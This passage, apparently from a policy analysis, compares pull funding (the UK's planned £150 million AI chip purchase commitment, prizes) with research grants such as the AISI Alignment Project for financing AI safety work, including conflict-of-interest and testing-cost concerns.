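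DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), updated in late July, still described the chip commitment as upcoming. DSIT planned to choose the winners that summer and have the chips running in early 2028, more than two years after the first announcement. In November 2026 the government announced an investment in Fractile, one of the likely bidders, without mentioning any award.

The government calls this an advance market commitment, but it is closer to an offtake agreement, because DSIT plans to choose its suppliers, as Frontier does, rather than buy from every company that qualifies.

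A £150 million order may have little effect on which chips get built. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* puts Fractile's latest funding round at more than £500 million and its value at over £5 billion. A company with that much private money would probably build its chips without the order, though a well-known first customer could help it attract more.

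The government also has a conflict of interest. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* names Fractile and OLIX as firms that could benefit from the commitment. The state's Sovereign AI fund has invested in both, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* describes the OLIX investment. A buyer that owns shares in a bidder gains when that bidder wins, so an independent laboratory should measure the chips against the benchmark.

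The government has announced no safety condition for the chips. Cheaper inference would make it cheaper to run monitors, but also to run the models they watch. DSIT pays for hardware security separately, through an £18 million research programme, which is push funding and about an eighth of the size. But DSIT writes that public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance. For example, it could require the chips in the £250 million purchase to prove what code they are running. Suppliers already want the order, so this may be the cheapest way for a government to use pull funding for AI safety. It would work only if the requirement did not drive away the best suppliers.

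A smaller British scheme might suit safety tools better. It makes the government an early customer for start-ups, which develop a product for a public body and keep the intellectual property. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* lists stronger cyber security among the scheme's goals, and the scheme has since grown to £180 million. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two contracts in December 2026, but neither was for a safety tool. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that one is worth £3.1 million, for military AI systems, and the other £2 million, for cheaper computing.

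A recent White House science report called pull mechanisms "powerful and underutilized", according to CGD, but this praise does not oblige anyone to fund them, for AI safety or for anything else.

### Grants as the alternative

Money for pull funding could instead go to research grants, such as those from the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, raised the project's budget from just over £15 million to £27 million. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after a review by experts and a moderation board. The average grant was about £450,000.

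Much of this work could not have been bought through a purchase contract. One team of economists is studying which rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control as it adapts to its users. Researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Nobody could have set a pass mark for either project in advance, and few professors could spend two years on one in the hope of a prize.

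At the same average size, the £150 million for chips would pay for about 330 grants. This comparison slightly understates the value of the chip commitment, since the government will also get chips that its researchers can use. If a prize ends without a winner, the funder keeps its money and can still make the grants later.

Grant programmes can be unreliable too. AISI first said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026, but later decided it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Researchers who had been counting on it lost an opportunity and perhaps some preparation time, but that is a smaller loss than building a product for a buyer who then backs out.

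### Money without grantmakers

CGD expects the AI boom to produce $37 billion to $100 billion of charitable spending a year over the next few years. Most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but even a small share could exceed what the field's few grantmakers can assess. Some people therefore favor pull funding, arguing that a prize or purchase commitment can pay out large sums without anyone choosing between hundreds of applicants.

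The argument is partly right, because a funder that buys traffic limiters doesn't need to read 800 proposals. But it still needs experts, much like those who assess grants, to write the specification, look for loopholes and test what suppliers deliver. The tamper test in the sample term sheet would cost $3 million for each design, or 3% of the $100 million in top-ups if only one supplier entered. With ten suppliers, it would cost $30 million and occupy 30 teams of skilled attackers for three months. In the nineteenth century, the Royal Agricultural Society of England spent several times as much to test machines as it gave in prizes.

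Pull funding saves the most labour when a single test leads to thousands of identical purchases. It saves very little when every entry is different, as in a prize for alignment research, because experts have to study each one. They also see more weak entries than a grantmaker who can reject a proposal after two pages. AI systems may eventually do some of this judging, as Delaney hopes, but the funder would then have to trust them to judge work on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

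A commitment may also leave the money unspent for years. If no supplier qualifies, a billion dollars in escrow will have supported AI safety only through whatever work it prompted entrants to fund themselves. That suits a donor who wants to pay only for success, but not one who expects the greatest danger within three years and wants people working on it now.

CGD points out that philanthropists have some advantages over governments as sponsors of pull funding, since they can make promises that outlast annual budgets and elections, and can act before a crisis makes the need obvious. They also don't have to provide most of the money. The Gates Foundation contributed $50 million to the vaccine commitment, and five governments contributed $1.45 billion. For verification devices, a foundation could pay for the prototypes, the specification and the first round of testing, and leave the large order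 to the governments that would rely on the devices.
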